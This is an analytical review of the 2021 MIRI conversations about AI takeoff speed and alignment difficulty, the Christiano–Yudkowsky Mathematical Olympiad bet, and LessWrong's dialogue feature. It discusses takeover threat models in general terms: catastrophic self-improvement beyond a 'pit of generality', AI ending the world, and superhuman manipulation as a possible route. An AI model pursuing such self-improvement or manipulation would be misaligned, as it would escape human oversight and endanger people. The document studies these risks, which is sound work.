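Yudkowsky proposed a more concrete crux when Ngo asked how designing nanomachines differs from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 already did well. Yudkowsky didn't think the two tasks were the same kind of problem, but said that if they were, people might be able to get nanomachines from a system as safe as AlphaFold 2. In the closing discussion, a reader described how such a system might work. It would learn to approximate quantum mechanics for small groups of atoms, then adjust designs to make, say, a more efficient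 molecular motor, while knowing almost nothing about people. Chemists could probably say more than the participants did about how the two tasks differ.

### Where Ngo and Yudkowsky got stuck

Ngo thought Yudkowsky was repeating a mistake from his earlier debate with Hanson, in which he had emphasised AI that improves its own design. By 2021, AI had become much more capable without improving its own design. When they met again on 14 September, Yudkowsky replied that his argument was about what happens once an AI is capable enough, and that it still held. He said he had overlooked a more boring way for capabilities to grow first. Ngo thought the theory of consequentialism might likewise be true but leave out something that shapes the years before it applies.

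Ngo therefore asked what new predictions the theory had got right. The theory rests on expected utility theory, which describes agents that weigh each outcome by how likely it is and how much they want it. Yudkowsky answered that it predicts that people want some things more than others and try to get them, which they do. He admitted that these predictions were obvious but thought they still counted as evidence. Ngo replied that very intelligent people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that advance predictions are the best protection against this.

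Soares suggested that Yudkowsky and Ngo had found a "meta-crux" about what people may conclude from what kinds of evidence, and asked each to paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said this would be harder than usual for him because he saw Ngo's position as "epistemic helplessness" and found it painful to write down. The discussion then moved on.

After publication, Wentworth offered a prediction of the kind Ngo had wanted. A bacterium can often turn one chemical into another and back again, but doing both at once would waste energy. Expected utility theory generalises this to predict that it should be possible to give every chemical in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients have a higher value than its products. Wentworth said that an exception with no hidden benefit to the cell would be strong evidence against the theory. The prediction answers the complaint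 that the theory predicts nothing new, but it provides little evidence about the kinds of AI that developers will build first, because bacteria have undergone billions of years of natural selection.

One apparent disagreement shrank when Yudkowsky explained what he meant by a "miracle". He had said that humanity's survival would take one, which Ngo took to mean an event with a negligible probability. Yudkowsky meant any favourable surprise that his model didn't predict, and thought people should prepare to take advantage of one. He put the chance of being saved this way below 10 per cent but wouldn't give an exact figure. After this, Ngo was much less sure how far they disagreed about the way AI systems think.

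By the end of the session, Ngo thought that a surprising amount depended on takeoff, and therefore on whether the world would spend years with AI that is very useful but can't yet take over. Yudkowsky didn't expect such a period.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

Christiano had set out his view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky criticised it line by line in the chat on 14 September, before the two argued directly. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth of 3 per cent a year doubles output in about 23 years. Doubling it in four takes about 19 per cent a year, so even in a "slow" takeoff, world output would grow faster than it ever has.

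A slow takeoff could also end very fast. Christiano imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as productive, then doubling its speed again after six months, and again after another three. If this pattern continued, all the later doublings would fit into a single year. He argued that each stage has a weaker one before it. If one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier another could have done it in a month, and that one would have started the explosion.

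Yudkowsky agreed that every technology has precursors, but denied that they must have a proportionate effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the biological equipment that humans have, but no space programme. He also gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where a small change in the number of further fissions each fission causes can have a large effect. After 10,000 generations, a reaction shrinks to about one 22,000th of its original size if that number is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001.

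In his essay, Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution selected for reproduction and produced general intelligence as a side effect, whereas AI companies are trying to make useful systems, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a very general mind, whatever the designer was aiming for. I find this convincing as evidence that a jump is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely one is when thousands of engineers are looking for every intermediate improvement they can sell.

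| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth before superintelligence | Rises far above normal for several years | Stays near its usual rate until everyone dies |
| The first AI able to end the world | A typical example of a technology that already earns trillions | Possibly a prototype from one laboratory, with no profitable predecessor |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding model | Earns little at first, then perhaps doubles its revenue every year | Could stagnate for five years or leap ahead in two |
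| AI doing AI research | Takes over gradually, before the crisis | May not take over the whole job before the crisis |

Yudkowsky's explanation for slow growth removed many of the apparent tests of these differences. He thought regulation held back the economy more than limits on technology did. He said people can already design a vaccine in a day, but then wait far longer for permission to sell it. An extraordinarily capable AI could therefore hardly affect economic output until it was powerful enough to ignore the regulators. Christiano then asked Yudkowsky whether he would be surprised if AI was a big deal in ten years but still fell short of AGI. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised.

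Christiano objected that someone who makes no predictions in advance shouldn't claim afterwards to have been proved right. Yudkowsky complained that he couldn't tell what Christiano's theory ruled out. They considered betting on whether Codex's income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but couldn't find suitable terms. Christiano predicted that the chip-maker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, such as TSMC, but Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast. Nvidia's shares went on to rise far more than TSMC's. Christiano also thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10 per cent in some year before a catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only when the world ended. They eventually agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

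For most of that first evening, nobody moderated Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion the way Soares had moderated Ngo's. Yudkowsky called Christiano's view "the Prophecy", and Christiano said he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had failed to understand him, wasn't trying, or was being annoying for effect. They spent a long time discussing whether anyone can measure the speed of AI progress. Christiano proposed tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought that would be interesting but wasn't sure it mattered. A moderator might have asked them what measurement would matter to both.

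### The pit of generality

Tallinn suggested a crux that connects the two debates. As he understood Yudkowsky, there is a "pit of generality" among possible AI designs, and any system that gets close enough to the edge is bound to improve itself catastrophically. Yudkowsky thought this was very probably true of a sufficiently capable AI, unless its developers had found a way to keep it open to correction. He placed the edge not far above human ability and perhaps below it. He thought the mathematician John von Neumann could very likely have improved himself this way if he had been able to access his own source code and experiment on copies of himself.

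In these terms, Ngo hoped that people could do enough with systems outside the pit, and Christiano expected the slope to be gentle enough for people to see it coming. Evidence about where the edge lies and how steep it is would therefore be relevant to both debates. But a system just outside the pit might look much like one far from it, so people might not get this evidence in time.

Shah also wrote a summary of the Ngo debate, which appears at the start of the last log. According to MIRI, he later revised it for the *Alignment Newsletter*. In the exchange after the summary, Yudkowsky said that any consistent story about how AI works will be less optimistic than a forecast that freely combines the features people would like to see. Shah said he didn't understand why that should be true of every consistent story. The question became one of the main subjects of the closing discussion on LessWrong.

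### The closing discussion

Ngo concluded that he and Yudkowsky had different attitudes to high-level abstractions, which had held back their more specific arguments. He found Yudkowsky's basic intuitions about intelligence fairly plausible, but not compelling enough to support the confident conclusions Yudkowsky drew from them. He expected further debate to run into the same obstacle, so he proposed that people instead try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to derive its conclusions for themselves. They might then find new ways to explain it, which could lead to clearer cruxes.

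Others argued about whether people should reason from a "mainline", meaning the detailed future they most expect. One commenter thought that Yudkowsky usually spoke from his mainline, while his opponents mostly said things that were merely not absurd. In one example from the logs, Yudkowsky had cited the US drug regulator's decision to stop hospitals from using their own Covid tests as a sign of how governments would handle AI. Ngo suggested a different lesson, that governments will restrict new technologies to avoid even small risks, even when the restrictions cause enormous losses. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning insane, and Soares warned him about personal attacks. Ngo then explained that he had been trying to show that Yudkowsky picked the pessimistic interpretation each time, and that the lesson he suggested wasn't what he mainly expected.

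Christiano rejected the idea that he lacked a complete picture. He said he considered many possible worlds and answered questions with probabilities, and that neat stories about the future usually turn out wrong. Shah similarly said that he was reporting a probability when he said "maybe X happens", and that he didn't see why anyone should aim for a single story in which every part is more likely than not.

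The defenders of mainlines replied that people who think only in separate features can combine incompatible ones, like someone who claims to picture a number that is both odd and even. Suppose you give a 40 per cent chance to AI companies cooperating on safety, and a 40 per cent chance to AI becoming so cheap that thousands of groups can build it. If you treat these as independent, you give both together a 16 per cent chance. But if cheap AI would make cooperation impossible, the chance of both is zero, and you might notice this if you tried to describe such a world in detail.

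Detailed stories have the opposite weakness. If a story has five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, the chance of all five happening is only 33 per cent. Each side could therefore use the other's method to check its own. Bensinger suggested something like this when he said that a person torn between two futures should work out two mainlines.

One participant asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a concrete story, as detailed as possible, in which things go well. Shah offered a document he had written a couple of years earlier, but said it was out of date and barely touched on how intelligence works, which he considered the more important point of disagreement.

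### Length and the missing procedure

Many readers found the conversations too long to follow. On the EA Forum, one asked for a short summary of the third session and received one of several hundred words, which its author called "comically oversimplified". The reader said this was still too long and was told that Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard alignment is and were discussing what might explain the disagreement.

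MIRI left the transcripts raw to give readers a relatively unfiltered view of the debates. Bensinger wrote the short descriptions in the index and didn't plan to distil the transcripts further, but he hoped other people would. He preferred summaries that covered part of the material in depth and gave the writer's own opinion. Some outsiders wrote such summaries. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* is part of a series that also covers Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo.

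The speakers talked about cruxes constantly, but it is fair to complain that they didn't use double crux systematically. Ngo once asked Yudkowsky whether it would be a crux for him if people could build AI that understood the world far better than humans but was much less inclined to pursue goals. Yudkowsky said he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence". He didn't say whether he would then expect alignment to be easy, and nobody asked him.

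They also set aside their most promising candidate crux, whether any pivotal act is possible with a fairly weak AI. Yudkowsky called this a big crux of his. He said that if someone found a pivotal act that needed only theorem-proving, it would immediately become the obvious thing to work on. Ngo suggested two acts that might require less dangerous systems. AI could monitor other AI projects closely enough for the United States and China to cooperate, or it could produce evidence of AI's danger that would frighten world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought the first was politically unrealistic and the second would require superhuman manipulation.

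They went no further with this because Ngo thought they both knew more about cognition than about geopolitics, and he found geopolitics more sensitive to discuss in public. Soares offered to delete sensitive passages before publication, but Yudkowsky was reluctant because the rest of the debate would make less sense without them. The plan to publish the conversation may therefore have kept them from discussing the question most likely to change one of their minds.

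### Who changed their mind

After the third session, Ngo said he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but hadn't yet changed his own much. He expected to move toward Yudkowsky's position after more thought, though probably not most of the way. Christiano's main update was learning that Yudkowsky didn't expect a sudden, hugely profitable AI, because Yudkowsky thought bureaucracy would get in the way.

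Shah said that Yudkowsky's point about regulation was fair and that it moved him somewhat towards expecting fewer widely used AI systems before dangerous ones arrive. He wasn't sure how much it changed his probability of doom.

Yudkowsky said before the takeoff debate that he couldn't remember Christiano's arguments ever shifting his views, although the progress of deep learning had shifted them a lot. In October he told Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. On 14 September he had said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars went on sale commercially, but two months later he withdrew that forecast and said only that this wouldn't surprise him. Companies now run driverless taxis as a business, which counts heavily against the first version and only slightly against the second.

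The strongest reaction came later, from a reader who had helped edit an early version of the first log. This reader had long found Yudkowsky's and Soares's arguments convincing, but had spent about two years building a community whose plans assumed the arguments were wrong. The reader wrote that the field had trouble taking the arguments seriously because many people's jobs and funding depended on the same assumption. The reader now considered building that community one of the biggest mistakes of their life, and thought that engaging more closely with the conversations would have prevented it.

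## The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad

The 2021 takeoff debate led Christiano and Yudkowsky to one disagreement about a forecast with a fixed date. Christiano gave an AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Yudkowsky won the bet, but its question was not closely related to the one they had been debating.

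### Why a bet was hard to find

Christiano had joined the debate partly to get Yudkowsky's predictions on the record. In comments on MIRI's takeoff log, he offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology. He said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts turned out about as accurate as his own.

Yudkowsky replied that their predictions differed mainly about the end, and that for the next few years both of them would mostly extrapolate the same straight-line trends. They had already failed to agree on a bet about Codex. Christiano wanted a threshold, because only a big jump in value would surprise him more than it surprised Yudkowsky. Both also thought a bet on Codex's income could be unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers might be slow to adopt a much better model and competition might keep its price down.

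Yudkowsky also named three things that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until after humanity had faced the risk from misaligned AI. He was happy to bet on growth, and offered a 25 per cent chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045. As with the growth bet they had considered earlier, Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

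Christiano preferred to solve this by collecting many small disagreements, but he and Yudkowsky ended up with only one. Yudkowsky might, for example, have given some startling event a 20 per cent chance and Christiano 5 per cent. If they had found five such events and none had happened, Christiano's forecasts would have done better by a factor of (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4, assuming the events were independent.

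### How they settled on the Olympiad

Theorem-proving came up almost in passing, when Christiano was listing what he expected from AI over the next decade. Yudkowsky said he might be more optimistic than Christiano about it. He thought AI might produce impressive demonstrations that earned no money.

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students, who get three problems and four and a half hours on each of two days. Each problem is worth seven points. Researchers had already proposed winning a gold medal as a "grand challenge" for AI, on the condition that the developers release the system publicly before the contest. Christiano and Yudkowsky dropped that condition because it had nothing to do with how capable the AI was.

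Christiano first said that AI was much more than five years from meeting the Mathematical Olympiad challenge, and gave about a 1 per cent chance of success in 2024. Yudkowsky said that success in 2024 wouldn't surprise him at all. When someone pointed out that Metaculus forecasters gave about an 8 per cent chance of success by 2025, Yudkowsky doubled that to about 16 per cent.

Christiano had been at the Olympiad in 2008. After giving a probability of under 4 per cent for 2025, he went through ten recent Olympiad papers to see how a very good theorem-proving program might do. Four looked out of reach, four looked tough but possible, and he could imagine a machine winning gold on the other two. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold. He raised his forecast to 8 per cent for gold and gave 4 per cent for solving the hardest problem.

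He also needed a rule for deciding which problem was hardest, because some problems that most students fail to solve can be solved by mechanical calculation. He would use problem 6 unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In those cases, he would use problem 3.

In February 2022, Christiano published both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and invited Yudkowsky to revise his. Yudkowsky's figure was still "at least" 16 per cent, so Christiano emailed him and then treated it as exactly 16.

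### The scoring

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. The score for an outcome is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of one forecaster's probability for it to the other's.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold by 2025 | 0.08 | 0.16 | Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit |
| No AI wins gold by 2025 | 0.92 | 0.84 | Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit |

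Gaining one bit doubles a forecaster's weight relative to the other. If you had trusted the two men equally, and on some other question Christiano said 30 per cent and Yudkowsky said 90, you would average them and say 60 per cent. After Yudkowsky gained one bit, you would give him two-thirds of the weight and say 70 per cent. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's share of the weight would have risen only from 50 to about 52 per cent.

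Christiano originally recommended this reweighting but withdrew it when a commenter called it far too strong. The commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 1.05. Christiano and Yudkowsky had each thought about the Olympiad for a few hours at most, so the outcome partly tested two quick guesses.

The expected gains from the bet were also small. If Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was right, he could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bit. By his own figures, Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04 bit. Either would have needed 20 or more independent questions like this one to expect a gain of a full bit. Christiano acknowledged that such updates are slow and that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

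Yudkowsky could have raised the stakes by naming a higher probability. If he had said 32 per cent, he would have gained two bits if an AI won a gold medal, but Christiano would have gained 0.44 bits if none did. Christiano encouraged him to name a higher number if he planned to claim more credit later.

### What Christiano promised to conclude

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would perhaps raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) His probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30 to 50 per cent, because gold would suggest that takeoff depended more on social facts and engineering effort than on the steady scaling-up of models. A gold medal would also be some evidence that his forecasts in general were too confident.

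Christiano's update from 30 to 50 per cent on a hard takeoff if an AI won gold implies that he thought gold about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff would be hard as if it would be soft. Given his overall 8 per cent for gold, the two probabilities are about 13 and 6 per cent. If no AI won gold, his credence in a hard takeoff should therefore have fallen only to about 28 per cent. Gold was close to being a crux for him, since it would have brought him to even odds. Yudkowsky made no matching commitment, and he would have learned little from the absence of a gold because he already thought one unlikely.

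Christiano also listed subjects on which the result would be nearly uninformative:

- how intelligence works, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems
- whether trends continue, because theorem-proving had almost no trend to extend
- whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because investment in theorem-proving had been low
- whether investors will put huge sums into economically important AI before the crisis, because theorem-proving has relatively little economic impact

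These subjects include most of what Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed about in the takeoff debate, so a jump of 20 percentage points in the probability of hard takeoff seems too large. Christiano thought many other questions did bear on these subjects, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one they disagreed on.

### Gold in July 2025

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced a system that had solved four of the six problems and reached silver-medal standard. Christiano had said in advance that he wouldn't update on a silver medal, which he considered much more likely than gold. A commenter on *AI achieves silver medal standard* pointed out that the system had taken up to three days on some problems.

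By then many people were trading on the outcome at Manifold, a prediction-market site, and they wanted to know what would count. Christiano set out his terms in a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to finish the system before the exam and keep to the contestants' time limits. The system could write many candidate proofs, but it had to choose one to submit, and partial solutions would get no credit. A company could not run a hundred separate attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

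The date caused more trouble because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano meant an AI built before the Olympiad it attempted. One trader argued that a new model should count if it solved the 2024 paper without having seen it. Christiano answered on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. He wrote that it wouldn't be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory based on an attempt at the 2025 paper late in the year, but that the two would then have been predicting different events.

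The dispute turned out not to matter. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, just after the contest, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Both used language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language within the time limits. Each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Olympiad coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. A commenter on Christiano's 2022 post later reported that the Manifold market had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming the result.

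Christiano's 4 per cent forecast fared better. Neither system solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem that his rule identified as the hardest. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system did solve problem 6, but the rule chose problem 3 that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The system failed to solve problem 3. Christiano gained no bits from this forecast because Yudkowsky had never given a number.

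One reader anticipated the gap between the two forecasts. In 2022, this former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest, argued that winning gold would be far easier for a machine than solving the hardest problem. The reader thought a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 exam while still being far from able to solve its hard combinatorics problem. The 2025 systems were much more general, but their marks followed the same pattern.

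### How much the result taught

Before the contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wrote in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that some results might cause excitement without revealing anything new. Its follow-up, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), argued that this was roughly what happened. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 50 is "brutal".

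| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Used long algebra where people need one insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Took the same direct route as people |
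| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 exam had only one, problem 6, which was exceptionally hard. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad that May, and the 2024 DeepMind system had solved one rated 40. The five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than those, so the failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

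This is a good argument about what changed in the summer of 2025. But the bet compares the result with what people expected in 2021 and early 2022, and by that standard it surprised even Yudkowsky, who had given it a 16 per cent chance. A forecaster's surprise at an event of probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits, which comes to 3.6 for Christiano's forecast and 2.6 for Yudkowsky's. Shortly before the contest, the Manifold price was 45 per cent, which left only about 1.2 bits of surprise, so most of the change in expectations had come before the contest.

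Epoch AI's point about the easy problems weakens the bet as a test. Christiano had warned in 2022 that a gold medal was a noisy measure, because AI would get several attempts and one easy exam could decide the bet. He was more confident that the hardest problems would stay hard for AI, and he was right about that through 2025.

The result also does little to support Yudkowsky's view of AI over others, because people with very different views of takeoff could also expect an early gold medal. One commenter on the 2022 post took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for different reasons, and believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16 per cent. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, and would have preferred a bet on which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion.

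Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained why his first estimates had been so low. He thought people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he most disagreed with. Christiano had corrected much of that error within a week, before seeing any new AI progress. He also said that progress in mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, so his forecast was low partly because AI had improved faster than he expected.

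Yudkowsky had said on Manifold that he expected the two of them to work out how their debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up. They don't seem to have published such an account, and neither seems to have said publicly how much the result changed his views. Christiano had said he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. One commenter who looked back at the post after the result had lost track of which underlying models had produced the disagreement.

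## Written dialogues on LessWrong

The 2021 MIRI conversations took place mostly on Discord, and fitting the logs into LessWrong's editor afterwards was slow. In 2023 the site's developers built a tool that let people hold such conversations on LessWrong and publish them as a new type of post, called a dialogue. Some of the early dialogues about AI were popular, but in a survey that year only a fifth of respondents said they knew how to start one.

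### The "Debates" joke

Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, announced an early version in *"Debates"* on 1 April 2023 and wrote that the MIRI conversations had inspired it. Participants would be able to prepare a debate in private or hold it live, and readers could comment on particular messages.

In the rest of the post, two chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude+, debated a proposal for supervising advanced AI by having two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Ruby told Claude+ to defend the proposal, but within a few messages it agreed that the method needed help from other methods, which Ruby called "kind of suspicious". By the end, the chatbots had exchanged wedding vows and quarrelled over an affair with Google's Bard.

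Readers weren't sure whether the feature was real. One thought it had to be a joke because debates didn't suit LessWrong, where people are asked in the comment box to explain, not persuade. This reader argued that debates split people into camps and make them want to win, and that audiences then confuse winning with being right. The reader thought anything worth debating would go better in an ordinary comment thread.

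A supporter replied that "debate" was the wrong word. The supporter wanted a public conversation between people who had agreed to it in advance, with no votes on individual messages, so that it wouldn't turn into a popularity contest. Someone suggested "dialogue", which the supporter liked. The critic then conceded having objected more to the framing than to the mechanism. Another reader defended competition, arguing that people who are trying to win search hard for evidence, but thought the sides should be assigned at random so that nobody became too attached to theirs.

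*Better debates* (2023), a blog post from the following month, proposed debates with no sides, winner or fixed proposition. Participants would think aloud together and treat a disagreement as a sign that someone's view of the world was wrong or incomplete. They would start with concrete questions that plenty of data could settle, such as whether to take a particular food supplement, and move on to harder subjects once the format had proved useful. LessWrong's dialogues were similarly open-ended, but people used them for AI alignment from the start.

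### How people write a dialogue

LessWrong opened its dialogue feature to all users in early October 2023 with the post *Announcing Dialogues*. The team had run about ten dialogues by then. To start one, a user clicked "New Dialogue", gave it a title and invited one or more people, who received a notification and found the dialogue among their drafts.

The editor works like a shared Google document. Each participant has a box to write in, and all participants can see what the others are typing. They can start replying as soon as they understand where a sentence is going, without cutting the other person off. Participants can edit their own messages before publishing, but a change to someone else's message appears as a suggestion for that person to accept or reject.

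Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, advised people to open a dialogue with a summary of a past disagreement if they knew their partner well, and otherwise with questions. He preferred both people to be online at once. He also suggested publishing after three or four substantial exchanges and adding more later, which would keep the dialogue short and show whether anyone wanted to read the rest.

A LessWrong post has to make sense to any reader, and anyone can join a comment thread. In a dialogue, a few people write to each other and everyone else can read the exchange. The LessWrong team expected people to find it easier to explain how they think the world works when they only have to explain it to one particular person. Publication also gives busy people a reason to take part, since many of them wouldn't spend hours on a private conversation.

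*New LessWrong feature*, a later announcement, added that some ideas may never be expressed except in a dialogue. Someone confused about AI may be far from ready to give a talk on it, but could still discuss the confusion with a friend. This is a reasonable case for using dialogues to get ideas written down. It gives less reason to expect the participants to find a crux, because the editor doesn't prompt them to say what would change their minds.

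### Finding a topic and a partner

Raemon noticed in 2017 that people who met to practise double crux often couldn't find anything to disagree about. Ben Pace's *Vote on Interesting Disagreements* (2023) was a quick attempt to solve this with a poll. Anyone could post a claim. Readers marked whether they agreed with it, and separately upvoted it if they wanted to read a dialogue about it. The best topics would have many upvotes and a fairly even split between agreement and disagreement.

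The claims about AI included:

- It is critically important for US and EU companies to build AGI before Chinese companies do.
- Working on methods for aligning today's kind of AI matters more at present than working on the theory of agents.
- It is wrong to protest AI labs.

Some people defined their claims precisely. One claim was that research into the inner workings of AI models was "quite unlikely" to let anyone "confidently assess" within ten years whether the models were deceptive. Footnotes defined "quite unlikely" as a more than 90 per cent chance of failure and "confidently assess" as having evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Others posted the same claim with several thresholds. Three versions put the chance that effective altruism had done more harm than good above 20, 50 and 80 per cent respectively, so a voter who answered all three gave a rough estimate of the probability.

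Pace was pleasantly surprised by the activity, which he put at around the 75th to 80th percentile of his expectations, and became more inclined to build a proper polling feature. One reader wanted people to submit all the claims before voting began, because early claims got more attention. The same reader wanted the votes hidden until each person had voted. The poll was an easy way to find disagreements, but people still had to look for the cruxes behind them.

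The team then tried to find dialogue partners for users automatically. The dialogue-matching page listed the people whose writing a user had upvoted most in the past 18 months. For each person, it showed how often the user had agreed with them, what they usually commented on, and which of their posts the user had read most recently. Users ticked the people they wanted to talk to, and the site revealed a tick only if it was mutual. It then asked both users about topics and format, suggesting topics mostly from Pace's poll, and opened a dialogue containing their answers.

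The privacy of the ticks caused an argument. The team had considered showing users a selection of names weighted towards people who had already ticked them, as long as seeing a name was never more than five-to-one evidence of a tick. If you thought there was a 10 per cent chance that someone had ticked you, seeing their name could raise it to 36 per cent at most. The team hadn't built this, but a commenter objected to the whole approach. Researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data, including film ratings from 500,000 Netflix subscribers. The commenter thought that anyone who judges such risks case by case will eventually get one wrong, so the site should use only public data or ask for consent.

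The developer in charge replied that the worst outcome was someone discovering who had ticked their name, and that a small team had more important things to do than prevent it. A similar leak soon occurred. One user, who rarely voted and so had a short list, was notified that somebody new was interested and saw that only one person on the list had recently used the page. The team answered that it sent these notifications only once a week and that the interested person might not be on the list. This made the guess less certain, but the user could still learn more than the team had intended.

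Another reader thought the secrecy was the mistake, since a notification that doesn't say who is interested, or why, is more annoying than a direct message. Others had no topic of their own but would happily talk to almost anyone who did, and wanted to be able to tick "interested" or "enthusiastic". One said their best matches all knew so much more than they did that a message would only distract those people from useful alignment research, a problem that software could do little about.

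### Elmore and Miles on protests

*Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* is about whether people worried about AI should protest in public. Elmore organises protests for a pause in AI development, and Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Jacobjacob, who led the work on dialogue matching, brought them together in October 2023 and facilitated the discussion. They began in writing, then switched to speaking and published a transcript.

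Miles had carried a sign reading "Careful Now" at one of Elmore's protests because he couldn't think of a stronger slogan he fully believed. Shouting for a policy felt almost dishonest to him when he saw at least a 20 per cent chance that it would make things worse. Elmore answered that people don't take slogans so literally, and that someone who sees "Pause AI" learns that AI is dangerous and that something can be done about it.

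They first looked for a crux in the burden of proof. Elmore wanted developers to prove that AI was safe before continuing. Miles thought this was wrong for most AI, which he expected to keep doing more good than harm, but agreed that AGI was different. Partway through, he said he was convinced that pausing would be better than not pausing. He still doubted that *campaigning* for a pause would improve matters, because political actions often have the opposite of their intended effect.

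At this point one of them suggested a possible double crux: that advocacy is intractable but the technical problem isn't. It was a good candidate because Miles found politics much harder to predict than engineering, while Elmore had trained as a biologist and was used to a procedure failing sixty times and then suddenly working. If Miles had come to see politics as no harder to predict than engineering, he would have lost his main reason for caution. But nobody asked either of them whether the claim would change their mind, and the conversation moved on.

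Later Miles described something closer to a gut feeling that "advocacy is dumb". He compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a clean room, and politics to mud wrestling. He worried that people who argue to win start to believe their own simplified messages, and he didn't trust anyone, including himself, to keep the two activities apart. Elmore thought people could switch between them. She also pointed out that protesting had been difficult and unpopular among her friends, so she hadn't drifted into it because it was easy. I suspect this aversion did more to keep Miles away from advocacy than his arguments about policy, and he expressed it only after a long and friendly conversation.

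Both reported updates at the end. Miles had moved towards thinking that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy was a failure of rationality, though he was "not completely sold". He still didn't want to do advocacy himself, but he wanted somebody to. Elmore said she understood his thinking much better and was more confident that many people in the community shared his aversion. The two reported changing their views more than most of the 2021 participants did, although they had started out closer in their views.

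Readers liked the dialogue between Elmore and Miles, which is listed on Miles's user page with 162 karma (LessWrong's weighted count of votes) and 30 comments. One reader said it was very rare to see people with different views really try to understand each other and keep track of their updates. Another asked why they hadn't discussed Russia and China, which might use a Western pause to get ahead. That could be a crux for many people who oppose a pause.

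### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil on timelines

Later that year, Habryka moderated *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written conversation between Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. The three began by estimating how long it would be until AI could do 99 per cent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely.

| Forecaster | Median | Main reason |
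|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | Agents built from language models need little more than extra scale and some tinkering |
| Cotra | 13 years | Much the same picture, but with more practical problems to solve first |
| Erdil | 40 years | A good chance that the whole picture leaves out something important |

The source of Erdil's disagreement was easy to identify. Cotra and Kokotajlo both forecast AI mainly from the growth of computing power, and Erdil gave a 50 per cent chance that such a model captured most of what mattered. He said he would have roughly agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of it. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

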